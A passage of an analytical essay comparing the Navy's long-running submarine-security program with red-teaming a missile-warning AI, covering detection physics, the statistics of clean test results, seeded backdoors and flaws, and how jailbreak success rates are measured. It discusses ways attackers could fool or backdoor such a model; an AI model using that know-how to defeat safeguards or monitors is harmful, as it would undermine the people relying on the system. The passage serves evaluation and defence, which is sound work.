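A worse omission was espionage. Rozmus writes that the program "completely overlooked" what a rival could do with secret operational data. John Walker, a Navy man who spied for the Soviet Union, worked for three years in the Norfolk center that controlled submarine operations. If stolen orders narrowed a submarine's possible location from 10 million square kilometers of ocean to 100,000, the rival would have only a hundredth of the area to search, even with the same sensors.

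### How physics can limit an attacker

A search that finds nothing for decades justifies confidence only if there is some reason to think it covered the alternatives. For the Navy's submarines, part of that reason is that every means of detection needs some physical trace to reach a sensor, and scientists can often calculate or measure how quickly the trace fades.

Antineutrinos are a good example. A submarine's reactor gives off these particles, and no shielding can stop them. But they also pass through detectors almost without effect. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, estimates how many a detector would register as a submarine goes by. For a 100-megawatt reactor and a top speed of 20 knots, the formula is approximately

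S = 0.31 × M × (v/20)² / x

where S is the expected number of detections, M is the detector's mass in thousands of tonnes, v is the submarine's speed in knots and x is its closest distance in kilometers.

A 20,000-tonne detector about 3 km from a submarine moving at 18 knots would register about 1.6 particles. Background events would add about 0.1 in six hours. If the alarm required two detections, it would catch the submarine about half the time. Such a detector might be of some use in the Strait of Gibraltar, but covering the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain equally well would take about 133 of them. The submarine could also weaken the signal by slowing down. In this formula, halving its speed cuts the signal to a quarter, but the real reduction would be smaller because the reactor also powers other equipment.

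Hallsjö's model gives a simplified, rough first estimate of the minimum equipment a rival would need, which sets a lower bound on cost. Better software could not reduce that minimum, because no software can recover particles that never interacted with the detector. The model does not show that detection is impossible.

Magnetic detection has a similar limit. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) puts the range of current airborne detectors at only hundreds of meters. Far from a submarine, its magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away would take a sensor about 1,000 times as sensitive, and natural magnetic noise would still interfere. Many sensors along a coast could cover a larger area, but again the rival would have to build them.

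These limits allow researchers in a small program to draw some conclusions about a much larger one. Babcock reported that American analysts had identified 13 Soviet institutes doing important research on submarine detection, an effort one intelligence official called "massive". The Navy was spending about $40 million a year on research to protect its missile submarines. It probably could not put in as many hours of research as the Soviets, but a measurement of how quickly a signal fades in seawater applies to any country's sensors.

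### The dispute over radar satellites

In 1978 an American radar satellite recorded narrow wakes behind ships, and eight years later scientists still had no satisfactory explanation for them. Because scientists did not fully understand the wakes of ships on the surface, they could not easily rule out that radar could detect some faint effect of a submarine below it.

The security program's technical director, Edward Harper, told the Senate in 1984 that this kind of radar could not detect submarines. *CIA Studies Sub Vulnerability* (Woodward and Babcock, 1985) quotes the public transcript, where a censor deleted something just before the word "submarines". The missing words may have limited the claim to submarines at certain depths or speeds, so an outsider cannot tell how strong it was.

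Congress gave the CIA $10 million to investigate separately. According to Babcock's sources, a 60-member group concluded that the science was too uncertain to dismiss radar detection. Some participants complained that the group was not independent, since it included Navy staff and contractors. The Navy said it had given the CIA all its information, including raw data from exercises.

Some Navy intelligence sources suspected the Air Force of raising doubts about submarines to win support for its MX missile. Adm. Kinnaird McKee, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion office, told Congress that "the ocean turns transparent every year at budget time". He also conceded that the Navy should run every experiment it could in case it had overlooked something.

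Intelligence on Soviet progress did not settle the matter either. Air Force staff at the NSA concluded from intercepted messages that the Soviet Union could find some American submarines, but their report was later withdrawn. One source said this was because the messages were a Soviet deception, while another blamed pressure from the Navy. The episode supports APL's decision to start from physics, because a rival can fake success as well as hide it.

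The government did not rely on the Navy's program alone. GAO's *Navy Research* (1991) describes how the Secretary of Defense's office ran its own long-term research on detecting submarines by means other than sound, while the Navy concentrated on devices it could use soon. *Stealthy Soviet Subs Have US Detection Experts Scurrying*, a 1989 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that the CIA had been testing detection technology at sea since the mid-1980s. The article treated these separate efforts as a sign of fragmentation, but they also protected against any one group's mistakes.

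### New sensors and AI

The argument about "transparent oceans" has continued. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a report from an Australian workshop, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that hiding SSBNs from future sensors may become "insuperable". The disarmament group BASIC has objected to the "uncritical" assumption that the submarines are invulnerable. In *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, Peck (2026) reported that the US Navy tested AI-powered sonar against submarines during a 2026 Pacific exercise.

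Two recent studies are more reassuring. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection. Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they occasionally collide, and Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines, because more sensitive systems also produce more false alarms.

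These studies are valuable partly because their authors can check the physics without access to the Navy's secrets, though they cannot check classified details such as the submarines' exact noise levels. Official assurances are less informative. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*, called SSBNs on patrol "virtually undetectable" at present. As with warning AI, the lack of a publicly known failure is weak evidence that the submarines are secure.

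The Navy has kept paying for the search. It requested $43.2 million for the program in fiscal 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *SSBN Security Tech Program* (2018). HigherGov's *SSBN Security Technology Program* lists a request of $63.3 million for fiscal 2026. The $40 million of 1986 would be well over $100 million in today's dollars, so the effort may have shrunk, although the figures may not cover the same work. The Navy asked for ideas about detection technologies up to 20 years ahead in a call for proposals that CBRNE Central reprinted.

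### Where a warning model differs

Physics would also help protect a warning AI, because its sensors record real events. An intercontinental missile must burn a lot of propellant to reach the roughly 7 km a second it needs. A red team could work out which infrared signals a working missile can produce, then concentrate on those. The Space Force could require the software to show an operator every signal in that range, however the model labels it. This would come close to the kind of bound the Navy has for submarines. But some fires, reflections and sensor faults probably fall in the same range. Otherwise, a simple rule could separate them from launches and nobody would need a learned model. Widening the range would bring back more false alarms.

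Within that overlap the model has to choose a label, and no equation like Hallsjö's describes its mistakes. Nobody can calculate how far a rocket's burn must change before a model labels it "other", the way an engineer can calculate how much weaker a submarine's magnetic field will be at twice the distance. A proof about small changes to known recordings would not cover everything a missile designer might do. Rocket physics also doesn't limit what an intruder could do by changing the data inside the computer.

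Test results for a model also go out of date sooner. They may not hold after the next retraining, while a careful measurement of how sound travels in the ocean can be useful for decades.

The Navy can also tolerate a partial failure. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that a disarming attacker would have to find, track and destroy every SSBN, probably at nearly the same time. In Woodward and Babcock's example, the Soviet Union could locate six of 20 submarines on patrol, and the other 14 could still retaliate. A breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet, but the attacker would still have to reach each submarine. By contrast, a single flaw in a filter could hide a whole attack, and every copy of the filter would have the same flaw.

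A warning AI is easier to test than a submarine in one respect. A sea trial needs ships, crews and good weather, while a tester can copy a model and run millions of recordings through it cheaply. A permanent team could therefore try far more attacks on a model than APL could on a submarine, at least until its tests required real rockets.

### What a standing program for warning AI would need

Parts of the Navy's program would be fairly easy to copy. The Space Force or the Pentagon could give a team its own budget for as long as warning AI is in service, and keep the team separate from the offices that buy and build the software. The team would need full access to the model and its data, occasional test burns in view of the satellites, and time to test each retrained version before operators relied on it.

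Retaining staff would be harder. Three members of APL's original planning team were still working on the program in 1992, more than 20 years after it began. The Pentagon's cyber red teams have struggled to keep experienced people.

The team's findings would have to lead to repairs, as they did when the Navy changed its equipment and tactics. A second group, with a different sponsor, should look at routes outside the first group's specialty and check that group's assumptions. After the Walker case, theft of the model by someone with legitimate access would be an obvious route to examine.

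The program's scientific understanding would be the hardest part to copy. APL spent much of its first two decades studying how the ocean and the submarines behaved. Rear Adm. Robert Wertheim, who directed the sponsoring office in the 1970s, said that "in the absence of understanding, any theory is a threat". A program for AI in missile warning would have to fund similar basic research into why models make mistakes, and it is unclear whether that research would produce laws as dependable as those for sound or magnetism.

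## How much a clean red-team report can prove

A defender has to judge a warning AI mostly by test results, because no law of physics describes its mistakes. For ordinary errors, statisticians can use a run of tests without a failure to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. For deliberate attacks, a clean red-team report is informative only if the team would probably have succeeded against a flawed system, and that probability is hard to measure.

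### The rule of three

If a system has probability p of failing each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this chance is about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

The trial of the false-track filter probably included about 80 real events, and the filter discarded none. That result puts the failure rate below about 3.7%. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 real events, or 50 years' worth at the present rate. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) notes that engineers recognized the general problem as early as 1989: a claim of one failure in a billion needs about a billion tests.

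The trials also have to be independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) corrects for related trials by dividing their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each related group and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If a filter's results on the nearly 200 missiles in Iran's October 2024 attack had a correlation of 0.1, the missiles would count as fewer than ten independent trials.

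The rule fails when an attacker chooses the input, because it bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose the filter would discard one in a million randomly chosen past launches. A test on 3,000 such launches would almost certainly be clean, and the limit of one in 1,000 would be correct. But a rival that had found a rocket burn that fools the filter would use it on every missile, and the filter might discard them all. Kaur points out that a clean test sets no upper limit on failures in use without an assumption that links the test inputs to the inputs the system will receive.

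More advanced statistics do not remove this problem. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance that an AI system's next session will produce a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The limit stays valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops when it is low enough. This could help the Space Force decide when it had tested a model on enough ordinary fires and reflections. But the method assumes that the test inputs come from expected use, or differ from it in a known way, and nobody on the defending side knows how a rival would choose its burns.

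### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model causes harm either at a rate p or at a lower, acceptable rate rp. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

This is the probability of a clean result from the worse model divided by its probability from the better one. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is the worse one by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is close to 1, the test has hardly changed anything. To bring the ratio down to a chosen value τ, a tester needs about

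n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

clean trials. The table uses r = 0.5, so the better model causes half as much harm. One bit of evidence halves the odds.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Evidence from 520 clean trials | Factor by which the odds fall | Clean trials needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.038 bits | 1.03 | 46,049 |
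| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.004 bits | 1.003 | 460,514 |

Kaur chose 520 because a widely used set of harmful requests for chatbots contains that many. The same clean result is fairly strong evidence against a common failure but almost no evidence against a rare one.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief that one result can produce within a given budget. If a laboratory can afford 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests of the same kind.

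Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but it shows why clean results shouldn't be dismissed altogether. A clean result can make it much more likely that a system has no usable flaw, and a defender deciding whether to use the system needs to know how much more likely. It can't prove that no such flaw exists, and on that point *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) is right to argue that a single flaw refutes a claim of security, while no amount of favorable evidence can confirm one.

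### When the testers are skilled

A red team chooses its inputs rather than drawing them at random. To cover skilled attackers, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the team's chances of success in a campaign: q₁ if the system has the flaw in question and q₀ if it does not. The likelihood ratio of n clean campaigns is then [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

If a red team has a 90% chance of succeeding against the weaker system (q₁) and a 10% chance against the stronger one (q₀), one clean campaign provides 3.2 bits of evidence that the system is the stronger one. That is about as much as 4,400 clean trials on a fixed set of requests at a harm rate of 0.1%. If q₀ is 85% instead, a clean campaign provides only 0.6 bits, because the team would probably have succeeded against either system. These chances are illustrative and were not measured from real teams.

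The second case could easily arise with a warning AI. A team that changes the numbers in an infrared recording directly might fool nearly any model, including one that no real rocket could fool, so its results would be weak evidence about missiles. If the team had to work within the limits of real rocket motors, it would succeed less often, but its results would be better evidence.

Kaur also warns against counting every attempt as an independent trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run a single campaign. The hundreds of thousands of attempts against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers therefore amount to far fewer independent trials.

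To apply this to a warning AI, suppose the red team can succeed only if the system has a flaw that a rival could use. The table shows the probability of such a flaw after one clean campaign. The middle column assumes a starting probability of 50%. The last column assumes 90%, which a defender might choose because Pentagon test teams found serious flaws in nearly all the weapon systems in GAO's review.

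| Team's chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Probability of a flaw, starting from 50% | Probability of a flaw, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 89.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

A clean report is almost no evidence that the system is free of flaws if it comes from the weakest of these teams, but it is valuable evidence if the team had a 90% chance of finding a flaw. Even then, a defender who strongly suspected a flaw beforehand should still think one about as likely as not.

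The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Kaur's rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the clean results if the system is flawed divided by their probability if it is sound. This ratio has to fall to 1/(L × O), where O is the prior odds of a flaw and L is how many times worse it is to deploy a flawed system than to delay a sound one. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the defender needs two clean campaigns from teams with a 90% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, or 90 from teams with a 5% chance. For missile warning, L could be far higher than 100.

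These totals assume that the campaigns are independent, but two campaigns by similar teams would not be. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding a flaw because it always finds nine kinds out of ten and never finds the tenth. Further clean campaigns by that team would leave the probability of a flaw at 9%. The security researcher Ross Anderson describes a similar effect in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), where software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, yet show several bugs soon after a second tester takes over. A defender would therefore usually learn more from a second team with different methods than from another campaign by the first.

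### Planting flaws to measure the team

A red team can come back with a clean result because the system is strong or because the team is weak, so the result alone does not show how likely the team was to find a problem if there was one. Kaur says that measuring this likelihood requires a positive control, a reference system known to have the problem. AI laboratories often build such systems, but almost none report how often their red teams find the problem in them.

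A defender could create a control by planting known flaws, called seeded flaws, in copies of the system. For a warning AI, engineers might train some copies with backdoors, make others easy to fool with a certain kind of burn, and leave a default password on a connected computer. The red team would attack the copies without knowing which had flaws or what the flaws were.

Suppose the team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws. The best estimate of its chance of finding a flaw is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the real system had a 50% chance of containing a flaw before the test, a clean report would lower that to 9% at a 90% detection rate, but only to 24% at a 68% rate. Narrowing the interval would take more planted flaws and more of the team's time.

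*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a red-team evaluation of programs that AI agents had built to check answers from untrusted solvers. The evaluation seeded 61 defects of six kinds to see whether the automatic checks would stop them. The checks at first accepted 14, including all seven tests that had been made meaningless. After repairs they accepted none. The exercise usefully exposed whole categories of defect that the checks had missed. But the perfect score after repairs does not cover backdoors that a program's own specification permits, because the evaluation did not build an example of one. Only a review of the specification could stop that kind of defect.

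Engineers can test a red team by planting flaws in a warning AI and counting how many the team finds, but they can plant only the kinds of flaw they know how to make. In the TrojAI contest, most detectors did worse on backdoored models from rounds they had not trained for. Similarly, a red team might find 90% of the planted flaws but hardly any of those a rival had spent years developing.

Suppose half of the flaws a rival might use are of familiar kinds, and the red team would find 90% of those but only 5% of the rest. Its overall chance of finding a flaw is then 47.5%, and a clean report would lower the probability that a flaw exists from 50% to only 34%. Seeding the system with known flaws can estimate the 90%, but the defender would have to guess the 5% and the share of flaws that are familiar.

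### A part-time attacker against 10 million hours

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used an example to argue that a defender could not avoid these guesses by testing far more than any attacker could. In his example, a large program has a million bugs, and finding any particular bug takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, the attacker, can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours of testing a year.

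With a million bugs, testing finds one every 1,000 hours on average, so in the first year Paddy finds about one and Brian finds about 10,000. Brian's are 1% of the total, so there is about a 1% chance that they include Paddy's. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need about 100 million hours of testing a year to find that many. The correct figures make the argument stronger. After ten years Paddy has found about ten bugs, and Brian has about a 9.5% chance of having found any given one, so he has probably missed about nine of Paddy's. Brian would need about 300 years to have a 95% chance of finding a particular bug.

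Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers to find one of those a year, but that is still far less effort than Brian's. A single change, such as a better compiler, might remove many bugs at once. Developers might also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs, much as Karger and Schell had proposed for Multics. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the people who write applications.

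The result depends heavily on the assumption that there are many bugs, all equally rare. The table shows the effect of changing one part of that assumption at a time.

| Flaws in the system | Average time to find a given flaw | Flaws Paddy would expect to find in a year, before any repairs | Brian's chance of finding a given flaw within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 billion hours | 1 | 1% |
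| 10 | 1 billion hours | 0.00001 | 1% |
| 10 | 10,000 hours | 1 | Nearly 100% |

If the flaws are few and hard to find, Brian and Paddy both miss almost all of them. Even a state that spent 5.4 million hours, roughly the labor of an operation at the top of RAND's scale, would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. If the flaws are few and fairly easy to find, Brian probably finds them all within days, but Paddy is as productive as in the original example until Brian repairs them.

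Some flaws in real programs are harder to find than others. In the 2002 paper, Anderson used a model in which testers find the easy ones first, so the failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time already spent testing. A common rule in safety engineering is that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it can run for an average of 100,000 hours without a failure. By this rule, after 10 million hours of testing and repair, a new flaw might take another 10 million hours to find. Paddy would have about a 0.01% chance of finding one in a year, but the state with 5.4 million hours would have about a 40% chance. A defender's testing does help in this model, but it has to be large compared with the rival's, and the red teams in GAO's review would have fallen far short of that.

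The evidence about real software is mixed. In a later textbook, *Security Engineering*, Anderson questioned whether bugs are independent, identical and found at random. The book describes Eric Rescorla's argument that removing one bug makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. But it also cites a 2006 study in which Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that the rate of new vulnerabilities in the core of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, fell over six years. That suggests OpenBSD did not have a practically endless supply of flaws. In the earlier *Software Security Growth Modeling*, Ozment fitted seven statistical models to 54 months of OpenBSD flaws. The models passed their tests only when he left out flaws whose discovery depended on earlier ones. Such dependence probably helps a defender, because one discovery can lead to several repairs.

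A small, carefully built program around a warning AI could resemble the cases with few flaws. The learned model may be closer to Anderson's original example, in which there are many flaws and each takes about a billion hours to find, since hardened Go programs kept losing to newly trained adversaries. But training those adversaries took less than a billion hours, so some of the weaknesses were neither rare nor hard to find.

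### Comparing attack success rates

When red teams do succeed, they often report the share of attacks that worked. A falling rate may not mean that a system has become safer, because the figures may not measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers calculate these rates for jailbreaks.

In one study, researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one. However, they judged the most promising of 392 answers to each request under their attack, and only a single answer under the older one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that repeating each unaltered request 50 times produced at least one forbidden answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison, the best sophisticated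 attack scored 88% on the same model, though the scoring method was different.

Scoring errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates still average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

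Most reported successes can also be false if the judge is weak. *Agentic Security* (2026) considers a judge that recognizes 90% of real jailbreaks but also flags 30% of harmless answers as jailbreaks. If 5% of attempts really succeed, about six of every seven reported jailbreaks are false. This should be less of a problem for a filter that either keeps a track or discards it, because testers can check the result by running the recording again.

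The number of attempts would still matter. A 5% success rate against a warning AI could mean that 5% of altered engine burns hid a launch, or that for 5% of missile types, at least one of thousands of altered burns did. The second figure is closer to what a rival would care about, since the rival could rehearse many burns and use the best one.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss red-teaming more broadly in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They say the main advantage of red-teaming over fixed tests is that a team can adapt to a particular system and look for its worst behavior. But they warn that a team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources. They also report doubts about whether red-team results are reproducible, because the outcome can depend on the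 team's members, instructions and tools and on the number of rounds. This variation also makes it hard to apply the success rate measured in one exercise to another.

### Repairs and cost estimates

Red teams can be worth paying for even if their clean results prove little. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to teams that only look for examples of bad behavior. One reproducible attack is enough to show developers what to repair, even if they don't know how many other flaws exist.

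How much a repair hurts a rival depends on rediscovery rates and on how many similar flaws remain. In Anderson's original example, repairing 10,000 bugs a year barely affects Paddy, but in the example with ten easy flaws, repairs leave Paddy with no flaws to use. If teams of similar skill need more and more hours to find each new flaw, the system is probably closer to the ten-flaw example.

Repairs also have to keep pace with attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers multiplying while defenders discover and patch flaws. With an attacker growth rate of 0.15, a discovery rate of 0.25 and a patching rate of 0.20, the expected total is 34 exploits. If both sides become twice as capable, attacker growth rises to 0.55 but discovery only to 0.50, and the expected total has no limit, even though patching rises to 1.20. The rates are assumptions, but the example shows why faster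 patching may not help if discovery is the bottleneck.

A red team's records can also help estimate what an attack costs. If a team needs $200,000 of labor to fool a model, an attacker with the same skills and access should not need much more. A defender can repair the flaw and repeat the test to see whether the next attack costs more. Such estimates can help compare designs or decide where to spend money, although a better attacker may know a cheaper route.

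Rewards for reporting flaws offer another way to estimate the cost of finding one. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* treats such a reward as a kind of economic guarantee that a system is secure at least up to the amount offered. *Security Engineering* reports that Apple offered up to $1 million in 2019 for the most serious attacks on iPhones, and that attacks on such devices could sell for a million dollars or more. If many people can examine a system, an unclaimed reward is some evidence that finding a flaw would cost more than the reward, or that finders have better offers elsewhere.

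A classified warning model has no such market, because few people could legally examine it. The Space Force could offer rewards to cleared specialists, but an unclaimed $1 million reward would be weak evidence about what a state could do in a top-priority operation, which might have a budget of up to $1 billion.
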